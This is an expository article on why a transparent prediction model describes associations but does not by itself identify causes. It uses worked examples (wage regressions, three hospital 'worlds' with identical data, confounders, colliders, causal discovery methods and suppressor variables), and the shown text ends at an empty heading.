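# Why a readable model does not by itself identify causes: description and causal explanation in transparent models

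## What a transparent model shows and what a causal claim adds

A transparent model is a prediction model whose full rule a person can read, such as a short formula, a small tree of questions or a table of points. Doctors use such models to screen patients, and lenders use them to score applicants. A reader might learn from one that each extra unit of X adds 0.5 to the prediction. Here X is a feature, or input variable, and the prediction is the model's estimate of Y, a real-world outcome such as a wage or a diagnosis.

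People read that sentence as three different claims. Suppose X is years of schooling and Y is hourly wage in dollars. As a claim about the model, it means that changing the schooling input from 12 years to 13, with all other inputs fixed, raises the predicted wage by 50 cents. As a claim about association, it means that among people who match on every other feature in the model, those with one more year of schooling earn 50 cents an hour more on average. As a causal claim, it means that if a policy kept people in school for a 13th year who would otherwise have stopped at 12, they would earn 50 cents an hour more on average than they would have without it.

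Arithmetic alone is enough to check the claim about the model. The claim about association can be false even when the arithmetic is right, because a model can fit its data badly. It is also easy to misstate. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* describe a model that scores hurdlers by height and weight. A positive coefficient on height means that taller hurdlers score higher than shorter ones of the same weight. It does not show that taller people are better hurdlers on average, because in a real population taller people tend to weigh more. The causal claim is usually the one people want, since it bears on whether to pay for more schooling, and it needs support that neither of the other claims provides.

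### Reading the main kinds of model

The schooling example is a linear regression. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds the results to a starting value:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

The coefficient b₁ is the change in the prediction for one more unit of x₁, whatever the other entries are. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression uses the same sum to predict the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". With a coefficient of 0.5, one more unit of x₁ multiplies the predicted odds by about 1.65. The change in probability depends on the starting probability, so 10% becomes about 15%, while 50% becomes about 62%.

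A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights, meant for use without a computer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea. It adds 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for one of at least 40, and subtracts 6 if the patient is female. A score above 1 is a positive screen. A 59-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 0 and screens negative, but when she turns 60 her score rises to 4 and she screens positive.

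A decision tree has a question at each branch and a prediction at each leaf, so a reader can follow the path of answers that leads to a given prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction, so the order of the rules matters. For example, a made-up list might read, "if more than three prior arrests, predict rearrest; otherwise, if under 21, predict rearrest; otherwise, predict none." The age rule applies only to people with three or fewer prior arrests, so quoting it alone misdescribes the model.

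The additive model, often called a GAM (for generalized additive model), replaces each straight-line term of a regression with a curve:

g(E[Y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[Y] is the expected outcome, and g either leaves it unchanged, for a numerical outcome, or converts it, for example to log-odds. Each f is a shape function, a curve that one can plot and inspect. Rudin and colleagues show one from a model of diabetes risk, with blood glucose on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the risk score on the vertical axis. To find how much a rise in glucose changes the model's risk score, one subtracts the curve's height at the lower glucose value from its height at the higher one.

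Linear models and decision trees are not always readable, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

### Faithful description

A faithful description accurately states how a model turns its inputs into its prediction. To describe an opaque model, analysts often have to build a second, simpler one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for how accurately the simpler model represents what the original computes. Analysts can describe a transparent model directly because, as Rudin and colleagues put it, small trees and small linear models already show which variables they use and how.

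A reader can still misdescribe a transparent model. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, models wages using a 1985 survey of 534 people and gets a coefficient of 0.0547 for education. The tutorial describes this as an increase of 0.0547 dollars an hour for each year of education. But the code fits the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so each extra year multiplies the predicted wage by 10 to the power 0.0547, or about 1.13, which is a 13% rise rather than five cents. The error is easy to catch because the model's rule is open to inspection, which is an advantage of transparent models.

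Correcting the slip does not settle the causal question. The same tutorial warns that its conclusions concern the model and not the process that generates wages. It adds that able people may stay in school longer, in which case the coefficient overstates the effect of schooling. Afroogh and colleagues make the general point that explanation methods, by default, explain "the model, not the world". They are writing about opaque models, but the point also applies to readable ones. It may matter even more there, since a reader who has no doubts about the description has less reason to pause before drawing a causal conclusion.

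### How coefficients came to be read as effects

The habit of reading models causally is older than machine learning. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) write in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* that researchers in many fields commonly ran a regression and then interpreted its coefficients as causal effects without considering whether anything justified it. The statistician Leo Breiman complained about careless use of regression in 2001. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him on the many articles "claiming proof of something or other because the coefficient was significant". Breiman's main worry was that researchers had not checked whether their models fitted the data, and he preferred algorithms that predict well. Bonvini and colleagues reply that such algorithms don't prevent causal misreading, because users can misread the importance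 scores of a complicated model just as easily as the coefficients of a simple one.

Researchers in interpretability then took up the hope of finding causes. Lipton's survey of what people wanted from interpretable models included causality, along with aims such as trust and fairness. He argued that a readable model can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment, but that its associations need not be causal, because an unrecorded factor may cause both variables. He also noted that the weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

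Terminology adds to the confusion. The glossary of Afroogh and colleagues counts "causal transparency for domain scientists" as one of two kinds of transparency, and Rudin observes that some people will not call a model interpretable unless it has a causal interpretation. She disagrees, arguing that past crimes help to predict reoffending without causing it. That is a strong claim, since a criminal record can lead to losing a job, which may in turn contribute to reoffending. But her argument doesn't depend on it, because a model can be readable and useful for prediction whether or not its features are causes.

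Some recent papers still treat a description of a model as an explanation of the phenomenon it models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that divide a prediction among its features, lists statements from published applied work, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". According to the guide, no standard method of this type supports such statements without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. The guide doesn't count these statements, so it is unclear how common they are.

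### What a causal effect is

A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to people under one course of action and what would happen to the same people under another. Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce the idea in their textbook *Causal Inference* with an invented example, which the UC Davis course notes *A Definition of Causal Effect* retell. Twenty relatives of Zeus have a life-threatening disease, and some receive a heart transplant. Each person has two potential outcomes: whether they would be alive five years later with a transplant, and whether they would be alive five years later without one. The effect for that person is the difference between these outcomes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers usually try to estimate the average effect across a group.

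In this family, the average effect of a transplant is zero, because half the family would die whether everyone had one or no one did. Yet UC Davis reports that 54% of those who received a transplant died, compared with 43% of those who did not. A model trained on the family's records would correctly predict more deaths among transplant patients, but a doctor who withheld transplants for that reason would not reduce deaths on average.

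Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, credits the potential-outcome approach to Donald Rubin and coauthors, who built on work by Jerzy Neyman from 1923. A second notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular, marks interventions with the word "do". E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among units that happen to have the value x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone set X to x for every unit. The causal effect of moving X from a to b is then

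E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)]

which is how Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define it for each feature in a table of data. Drop the two "do"s and the formula describes an association. In Zeus's family the version with "do" gives zero, and the version without it gives 11 percentage points.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether the two versions agree depends on which variables cause which. Researchers draw this as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Another variable can play three common roles in the diagram.

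A confounder is a common cause of the feature and the outcome:

X ← Z → Y

Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* gives the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because warm weather increases both. Banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. A scikit-learn tutorial, *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, shows the same problem by simulating 10,000 people whose wages follow a known formula. A college degree adds exactly 2 dollars an hour. Ability also raises wages and makes a degree more likely. A linear regression that includes ability recovers the formula's coefficients. Leaving ability out inflates the coefficient on the degree, and the formula implies a value close to 3. Yet R², the share of the variation in wages that the model accounts for, only falls from 0.975 to 0.968. The smaller regression is readable and fits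 very well, but it overstates the effect of a degree by about half.

A mediator lies on the route from the feature to the outcome:

X → M → Y

Suppose each unit of X adds one unit to M, each unit of M adds 2 to Y, and X affects Y only through M. A linear regression of Y on both features gives M a coefficient of 2 and X a coefficient of 0. These coefficients describe the model correctly, since changing the X entry doesn't change its prediction if the M entry stays the same. But raising X by one unit in the world would raise Y by 2, because M would rise too. Flaxman and colleagues found the same pattern in a more complex predictor, where the feature at the start of such a chain had low importance for prediction, although manipulating it would have had a large effect.

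A collider is a variable that two others both cause:

X → C ← Y

Adding a feature to a model can create an association as well as remove one. Suppose two coins, X and Y, are tossed independently, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. Among the tosses where the bell rang, Y is certain to be heads if X is tails, but has even odds if X is heads. A linear regression that predicts Y from X and the bell (counting heads and a ring as 1) therefore gives X a coefficient of −0.5, even though the coins are independent.

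The outcome may also cause the feature. Bonvini and colleagues use this case to show how little the choice of model matters. If Y causes X, then X predicts Y, but it is wrong to interpret any such model as showing the influence of X on Y. The 4 points for hypertension in the sleep apnea table would be equally useful for screening whether apnea raised blood pressure or high blood pressure caused apnea.

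In a real dataset these roles mix, and the coefficients alone don't distinguish them. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an outcome and five features from a known causal diagram and fitted a linear model. The model predicted well, with an R² of 0.943. All five coefficients had nearly the same absolute value, between 0.32 and 0.35, though three of the five features do not cause the outcome.

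### Observational data and identification

Most transparent models learn from observational data, in which nobody assigned the feature of interest at random. Random assignment would remove every arrow into X and so eliminate every confounder. For example, if a coin toss decided who got a degree, ability would have no influence on who got one. Without random assignment, the analyst has to argue that the effect can still be recovered from the data.

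That argument, called identification, shows that the data, together with stated assumptions, determine a single value for the causal effect. Flaxman and colleagues define effects as identifiable when every causal model that the assumptions allow and that would produce the same observed data gives the same values for them. Identification is separate from having enough data. In the simulated wages, an analyst who has recorded ability and correctly assumes that nothing else confounds the comparison can work out the 2 dollars. If ability is missing, adding a million simulated people would only help the analyst estimate the inflated figure more precisely.

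The assumptions have to come from outside the fitted model. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the field as the study of the consequences of interventions and say it requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, also stresses the assumptions that underlie all causal inferences. Buijsman quotes Pearl as saying that these assumptions are untested in observational studies.

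*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) shows how an outside assumption can change which variables a model relies on. The researchers trained models to predict a variable called energy, whose true causes they knew. Ordinary training gave substantial importance to a variable called personnel, which has no causal link to energy. When the researchers trained the model in accordance with the causal diagram, it relied on the two real causes. The improvement came from the diagram, which the researchers supplied. They could not have inferred it from the first model, because different diagrams can fit the same data equally well.

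## Why one readable model fits several causal explanations

Suppose a hospital records two numbers for each patient: X, how much of a drug the patient received, and Y, how many days the patient stayed. Both count from the hospital's average, so X = 1 means one dose more than average and Y = −2 means a stay two days shorter than average. An analyst fits a linear regression and gets

prediction = 0.5X

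In the model, one extra dose raises the predicted stay by half a day. The three hypothetical cases below all produce this model, but the answer to whether the hospital should cut doses is different in each.

### Three worlds with the same data

In World A the drug works, but sicker patients get more of it. Let U be how ill a patient is, which the hospital doesn't record, and let e stand for everything else that influences the dose. U and e are independent standard normal variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

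X = U + e

Y = −X + 3U + noise of variance 1

In World B the drug prolongs the stay, and nothing else connects the two. X has variance 2, and

Y = 0.5X + noise of variance 5.5

In World C the drug does nothing to the stay. Patients who stay longer simply receive more doses. Y has variance 6, and

X = Y/6 + noise of variance 11/6

X in World B, Y in World C and all the noise terms are also normal with mean 0. Each noise term is independent of the variables that come before it.

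We can check that the data match using two rules. The variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying a variable by k multiplies its variance by k². In World A, Var(X) = 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting U + e for X in the second equation gives Y = 2U − e + noise, so Var(Y) = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The covariance, which measures how far X and Y move together, comes from the two terms they share. U contributes 1 × 2 and e contributes 1 × (−1), so Cov(X,Y) = 1. In World B, Var(Y) = 0.25 × 2 + 5.5 = 6 and Cov(X,Y) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. In World C, Var(X) = 6/36 + 11/6 = 2 and Cov(X,Y) = 6/6 = 1.

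| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Var(X) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Var(Y) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cov(X,Y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best prediction of Y from X | 0.5X | 0.5X | 0.5X |
| Effect of one more dose on the stay | −1 day | +0.5 day | none |

The means, variances and covariance of two jointly normal variables determine their joint distribution. Every probability involving only X and Y is therefore the same in each world, not just the numbers in the table. The slope of the regression line is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X) = 1/2 in each.

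The effects differ because an intervention replaces the equation for X and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. If the hospital sets everyone's dose to x in World A, illness no longer influences the dose, and Y = −x + 3U + noise. U averages zero, so the average stay is −x, and raising the dose by one shortens it by a day. In World B the average stay is 0.5x. In World C the equation for Y doesn't include X, so changing the dose doesn't affect the stay. If the hospital interpreted 0.5 as a causal effect and cut every dose by one, stays would shorten by half a day in World B, stay the same in World C, and lengthen by a day in World A.

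### The omitted-variable formula

Where does the 0.5 in World A come from, if the effect is −1? Write the outcome as

Y = τX + γU + noise

where τ is the effect of X, γ is the hidden cause's coefficient, and the noise is uncorrelated with X. Take the covariance of each side with X:

Cov(X,Y) = τ Var(X) + γ Cov(U,X)

Then divide by Var(X):

slope = τ + γ × Cov(U,X)/Var(X)

The fraction at the end is the slope from a regression of U on X, or how much sicker, on average, a patient with one more dose is. In World A it equals 1/2, so the slope from a regression of length of stay on dose is −1 + 3 × 1/2 = 0.5. Each extra dose shortens the stay by a day, but patients given one more dose are also half a unit sicker on average, which adds a day and a half.

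The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula, though Cochran credited Fisher. The textbook proves the sample version by algebra alone, so the formula links the coefficients of three regressions (Y on both variables, Y on X alone, U on X) in any dataset, whether or not any of them is a correct model. The formula measures causal bias only if the regression that includes U gives the correct causal effect of X on Y.

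A hidden cause doesn't always bias the estimated effect of a treatment. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the hidden cause U is standard normal, the treatment is U², and the outcome is the treatment's effect plus U. U completely determines the treatment and the rest of the outcome, yet the slope is exactly right because U and U² are uncorrelated. However, nobody can check this from records that leave out U.

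The formula can't be solved for τ either, because the data supply only the slope. Suppose X = U + e as before, but the effect τ varies. Setting γ to 1 − 2τ keeps the slope at 0.5, and setting the noise variance to 5.5 − γ²/2 keeps Var(Y) at 6. This works for every τ between about −1.16 and 2.16, beyond which the noise variance would have to be negative. So World A is one of infinitely many worlds with a hidden cause and the same data. In all of these, illness accounts for half the variance in dose. If it accounted for a larger share, the range of possible effects would be wider, growing without limit as the share approached 100%.

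### More data, better accuracy, simpler models

The usual 95% interval for the slope extends about 0.33 on either side of the estimate with 100 patients, and about 0.003 with a million. In World A, as with the simulated wages, the extra data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

The same construction works at any level of accuracy, not just for a weak fit like 0.5X, which accounts for only a twelfth of the variance in Y. Suppose X and Y each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.99, so that R² is 0.98. The effect of X on Y is 0.99 if X causes Y, and zero if Y causes X or if a hidden variable causes both. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital can't distinguish these explanations, because their records follow the same distribution. Nor can a neural network, which at best would learn the same straight line. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive a version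 of the omitted-variable formula that covers flexible machine-learning models.

Adding a variable can make a model more accurate while moving a coefficient away from the causal effect. In World A, the coefficient moves in the right direction. If the hospital starts recording illness, a regression on X and U has an error variance of 1 instead of 5.5, and the coefficient on X changes from 0.5 to −1. (*Linear Model and Extensions* calls such a change of sign Simpson's paradox.) In World B, suppose we add the patient's bill, which equals the length of stay plus noise of variance 0.5. The error variance drops from 5.5 to about 0.46, but the coefficient on X drops from 0.5, the correct effect, to about 0.04. Deciding which variables belong in the model requires a causal diagram, which an accuracy score cannot replace.

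The model is already simple, with a single coefficient. Worlds B and C are also equally simple, each with two variables, one arrow and three numbers to estimate, so preferring simpler causal explanations doesn't help us choose between them. That preference might count against World A, but only because the hospital didn't record how ill its patients were.

Knowing something about the hospital would help more. If every patient gets all their doses on the first day, the length of stay can't influence the dose, which rules out World C. The effect could still be −1, +0.5, or any other value that a hidden cause could disguise.

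### Readable models as a source of hypotheses

Readable models can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, which is Lipton's defence of them. His examples of associations that a simple regression might reveal are thalidomide with birth defects and smoking with lung cancer, and both turned out to be causal. The association between dose and stay in the hospital model is also worth studying. Unless it comes from chance or from how patients got into the records, some causal connection explains it, and a trial that assigned doses at random would show which one.

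Still, the three answers are only hypotheses until the trial is run. The model gives no reason to expect one over the others, and it doesn't even show whether the drug helps or harms. A researcher who reports "the model suggests that the drug prolongs stays" has picked World B without giving a reason.

A team that tests only the features with large coefficients will also miss some causes. If a unit of illness in World A added two days to the stay instead of three, the drug's slope in the regression would be −1 + 2 × 1/2 = 0. Each dose would still shorten the stay by a day, but the team would not test the drug.

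Buijsman similarly regards causal structures that researchers extract from neural networks as candidate explanations, which are useful starting points but need to be refined with tests that involve interventions. He argues that a predictive model does not account for confounders or for how its inputs affect one another. This applies equally to a regression with one coefficient.

### What conditional independence adds

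A more serious objection is that causal discovery algorithms can sometimes infer the direction of the arrows from data alone. The field has produced real results. To assess the objection, we need to know what information these algorithms use that an ordinary regression does not, and what they have to assume.

The oldest approach is to test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no more information about the other. In a chain X → Y → W, for example, X and W are associated, but the association disappears among cases with the same Y. Conditioning on a collider can instead create an association. The two coins in the earlier example were independent overall but dependent given that the bell had rung. So if an algorithm finds two variables that are independent but become dependent given a third,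 it can draw arrows from both into the third.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a classic version, the PC algorithm. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. It then turns as many of the remaining links into arrows as their pattern allows.

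The PC algorithm assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than two effects that cancel out. This assumption excludes cases like the altered World A, in which the drug works but the slope is zero. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, simulated such a case, in which X₁ raises X₃ directly and lowers it by the same amount through X₂. The PC algorithm and a second method of the same family returned the same wrong diagram in all 100 runs, with X₃ as a cause of X₂ and no link between X₁ and X₃.

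Even when the assumptions hold, several causal diagrams can fit the same data. The chain X → Y → W, the reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W all make X and W independent given Y. Ni (2026) works through this case for linear effects and normal noise in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. In the first diagram, if one unit of X adds b to Y and one unit of Y adds c to W, the effect of X on W is b × c, whereas in the other two diagrams X has no effect on W.

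Some algorithms always return a complete diagram, but that diagram may be unreliable. Buijsman reports that a method using neural networks to score candidate diagrams was run 100 times on the same dataset. It found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times.

Tests of conditional independence cannot distinguish the three worlds. The hospital recorded only two variables, so there is no third to hold fixed, and a test can show only that X and Y are associated, as they are in all three worlds. The PC algorithm would return a link with no direction. Worse, it assumes there are no hidden causes, which would exclude World A from the start. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden causes. Sani and colleagues explain that some patterns among recorded variables can rule out hidden causes, but two variables are too few to form such a pattern.

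### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Another approach examines the residual, the part of the outcome that a regression leaves unexplained. Suppose X is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, and Y is X plus a second toss of the same kind. Regressing Y on X leaves the second toss as the residual, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and a residual of X − Y/2. This residual is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and either +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It averages zero at every value of Y, so the line fits well, but the size of the residual depends on Y. Only the regression of Y on X, which follows the causal direction, leaves a residual that is independent of the input.

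LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) extends this idea to many variables. It assumes linear effects, no feedback loops, no hidden common causes and independent noise that does not follow a normal (Gaussian) curve. Under those assumptions, as Ni explains, it recovers every arrow and the size of every effect, so observational data can sometimes reveal causes.

The test cannot distinguish the three worlds because X and Y are jointly normal in each. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, and a regression's residual is always uncorrelated with its input. So in all three worlds, Y − 0.5X is independent of X, X − Y/6 is independent of Y, and both directions pass the test.

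Peters and Bühlmann showed that a Gaussian distribution still determines the arrows of a linear model if all the noise terms have equal variance and nothing is hidden. But whether the equal-variance assumption holds depends on the units. World B satisfies it if the stay is measured in units of about 1.66 days, and World C satisfies it if the units are about 1.81 days.

Real data are rarely exactly normal. If the noise in World A were not normal, the data could show that X affects Y, but they still wouldn't determine the size or sign of the effect. The outcomes Y = −X + 3U + noise and Y = 2X − 3e + noise are identical, because both equal 2U − e + noise. The dose has two sources, U and e, and someone who sees only X and Y can't tell which of them also affects the stay directly. Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*,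 swap the roles of the two sources in this way to show that two different effects can produce identical data. With World A's numbers, the two effects are −1 and +2, and neither matches the regression's 0.5.

Narrowing infinitely many candidates to two is still progress. In *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables*, Salehkaleybar, Ghassami and colleagues (2019) prove that the order of causes can still be recovered under faithfulness. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, their method correctly distinguished a case where one variable affected another from a case where a hidden cause produced the whole association. A hospital with this result would know that its drug changes the length of stay, but not whether the drug shortens or lengthens it.

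### What a second environment adds

The remaining approach needs data from more than one setting, or environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that a causal model's predictions generally keep working when someone intervenes on the inputs, while those of other models can be badly wrong. Their method tests whether the outcome depends on each set of features in the same way in every environment. It then reports as causes only the features that belong to every set that passes, as *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) describes.

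Suppose the example includes a second hospital, where doctors vary the dose more for reasons unrelated to the patient. This adds an independent component with variance 2 to X, so Var(X) becomes 4, and nothing else changes. In World B the slope stays at 0.5. In World C the covariance is still 1, so the slope falls to 0.25. In World A the omitted-variable formula gives −1 + 3 × 1/4 = −0.25. The three worlds now have different slopes, although everything is still Gaussian.

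In World B the method correctly identifies X as a cause. In World C the stays follow the same distribution in both hospitals whatever the doses, so the method correctly identifies no cause. In World A no model is stable, with or without X, so the analyst can tell that an assumption has failed. An ordinary regression can hide this instability. If the analyst pools equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals in World A, the covariances of 1 and −1 cancel, and the slope is zero.

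This method requires that the change of environment not alter how the outcome arises. If the second hospital also discharges patients sooner, the comparison is no longer valid. The basic version also assumes that there is no hidden common cause, because hidden variables destroy the stability it looks for (*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, 2025). The environments must also differ enough, or models with spurious features can pass (*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, 2026). Even with suitable environments, a stable set may contain more than the causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes are the unique smallest stable set under certain conditions on the environments, and its simulations confirm that larger sets containing them also pass.

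Someone who knows why the doses varied more at the second hospital can also calculate the drug's effect. The extra variation has nothing to do with illness, so any extra covariance with the stay must come from the drug. Var(X) rises by 2, so the effect is the change in covariance divided by 2. In World A the covariance goes from 1 to −1, which gives −1. In World B it goes from 1 to 2, which gives 0.5, and in World C it doesn't change, which gives 0. All three answers are correct, but they depend on being right about why those doctors varied the dose.

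## Stating what the model says without adding to it

A causal argument that uses a fitted model should begin with a correct description of that model. For the hospital's regression, that means writing "each dose adds half a day to the predicted stay" rather than "each dose adds half a day".

### One true sentence for each term

When a model has several features, the sentence also needs the phrase "other features held fixed". The phrase refers to a subtraction. Take two records that have the same x₂ and differ by one unit in x₁:

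[b₀ + b₁(x₁ + 1) + b₂x₂] − [b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂] = b₁

When we subtract the model's predictions for two people who differ in x₁ but have the same x₂, the b₂x₂ terms cancel. Here, "held fixed" means only that x₂ drops out of this subtraction. It doesn't mean that anyone kept x₂ constant in the world, or even found two such people.

The subtraction doesn't work term by term when two terms share a feature. If a model contains 2 × age − 0.02 × age², age can't change while age² stays the same, so a sentence about how the prediction varies with age has to cover both terms. Together they raise the prediction by 0.38 between ages 40 and 41, and lower it by 0.42 between 60 and 61.

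Additive models that include terms for pairs of features have the same problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, use the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where the pair term min(x₁, x₂) is the smaller of the two values. If x₂ is 3, moving x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the total by 0.9, because the pair term rises by 1 and the x₁ term falls by 0.1. The curve for x₁ slopes downward, so a description based on that curve alone would get the direction wrong.

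A sentence about a shape function should compare two points on the curve, because the height at a single point has no meaning of its own. Adding 3 to every point on one curve and subtracting 3 from every point on another leaves all predictions unchanged. Software often shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. The height at a person's value is then the difference between that person's contribution and the average contribution in the training data.

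A decision tree has no term for each feature, so it is most naturally described leaf by leaf, as in "for patients over 60 with hypertension, the tree predicts apnea". Changing one answer near the top can send a record to a branch with quite different questions, so no single number summarises how the prediction depends on a feature.

### Comparisons that match nobody

Subtracting one prediction from another works for any feature values, including impossible combinations. A wage model might use age, years of schooling, and years since leaving school. For people who started school at six and never took a break, years since leaving equals age minus schooling minus six. None of them could have had another year of schooling without a different age or number of years since leaving. The model still has a coefficient for schooling, but it depends entirely on the few people who started late or took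 a break.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an extreme example. One feature is an exact copy of another, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model is x₁ − x₂, so it predicts zero for every real record. Raising x₁ by one while holding x₂ fixed raises the prediction by one, but no real record can have x₁ different from x₂. Permutation importance, a common score, measures how much the error grows when one column of the data is shuffled. Shuffling x₁ creates these impossible records and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ appears important although it is unrelated to the outcome.

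An analyst can check for this problem by counting the pairs of real people who differ on the feature in question but roughly match on the others. If there are hardly any, the analyst should say so when describing the term.

### A feature with a weight but no information of its own

Suppose one feature mixes the outcome y with an irrelevant disturbance d, and a second feature records the disturbance alone:

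x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

where d is unrelated to y. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. For someone with y = 3 and d = 2, the features are 5 and 2, and the prediction is 3. The weight on x₂ is −1, the same size as the weight on x₁, but a person who knew only x₂ could do no better than guess the average of y.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, which is a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. The model needs x₂ to be accurate. If y and d have equal variance, dropping x₂ lowers the best weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.5, and the model then accounts for only half the variance in y.

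Suppressors can easily arise in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the sex-specific baseline, so it gives sex a weight. A clinician who sees that weight might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

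Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with numbers. Patients come for a diabetes test, but they have eaten breakfast against the doctor's instructions. Their blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, which we can take to be in grams, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. From these numbers one can work out the best possible predictor, which is a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. Ten more grams of carbohydrate therefore multiply the predicted odds of diabetes by about 0.2.

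Among patients with the same glucose reading, the model predicts a lower risk of diabetes for those who ate a larger breakfast. These patients are in fact less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains more of their glucose. Glucose is a collider, since breakfast and diabetes both raise it. It would be a mistake to recommend large breakfasts as a way to prevent diabetes.

### The dispute over readable weights

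Suppressors have led some researchers to doubt that readable models are easier to interpret than opaque ones. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-hoc attribution methods, which score a model's features after training, should give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods, including LIME and Shapley values, fail this test because they can give importance to suppressors. Several others use the weights as the scores when the model is linear. If those scores are misleading, so are the weights that a person reads directly from a linear model, and the same problem affects the curves of an additive model.

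Haufe and colleagues also argue that identical weights can play different roles in different data. In the example above, the weight of −1 on x₂ removes noise. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and y were the difference between them, the −1 would instead reflect information that x₂ carries about y. The formula is x₁ − x₂ in both cases. They conclude that even a simple model cannot be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. They also complain that people who call such models interpretable rarely say which interpretations they have in mind.

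They add that a linear model can give a suppressor an arbitrarily large weight. A weight's size depends on its feature's units, so this is less worrying than it sounds. Recording a feature in kilometres instead of metres, for example, multiplies its weight by 1,000. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation puts the weights on a common scale. In their example, the suppressor's rescaled weight is always smaller than the other feature's, but it still isn't zero.

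The weight accurately describes the model. If x₂ rises by one while x₁ stays the same, the prediction falls by one. The weight also reflects a real association among people with the same x₁. Among those with x₁ = 5, people with x₂ = 2 have y = 3, and people with x₂ = 3 have y = 2. Ewald and colleagues distinguish a feature's association with the outcome on its own from its association given the other features, and show that neither implies the other. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses lands heads. Neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. In another, the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ is a slightly noisy copy of x₁, so x₂ is strongly associated with the outcome but adds nothing once x₁ is known.

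The reply is a good defence of the weight, but readers need more information. Someone auditing a hiring model might find a weight on sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model might be using sex to predict job performance, or removing an irrelevant sex difference from another feature. The weight is a correct description in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from it which is happening. It helps to write two sentences for each feature, one about its weight in the full model and one about its association with the outcome on its own.

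### Activation patterns and PatternGAM

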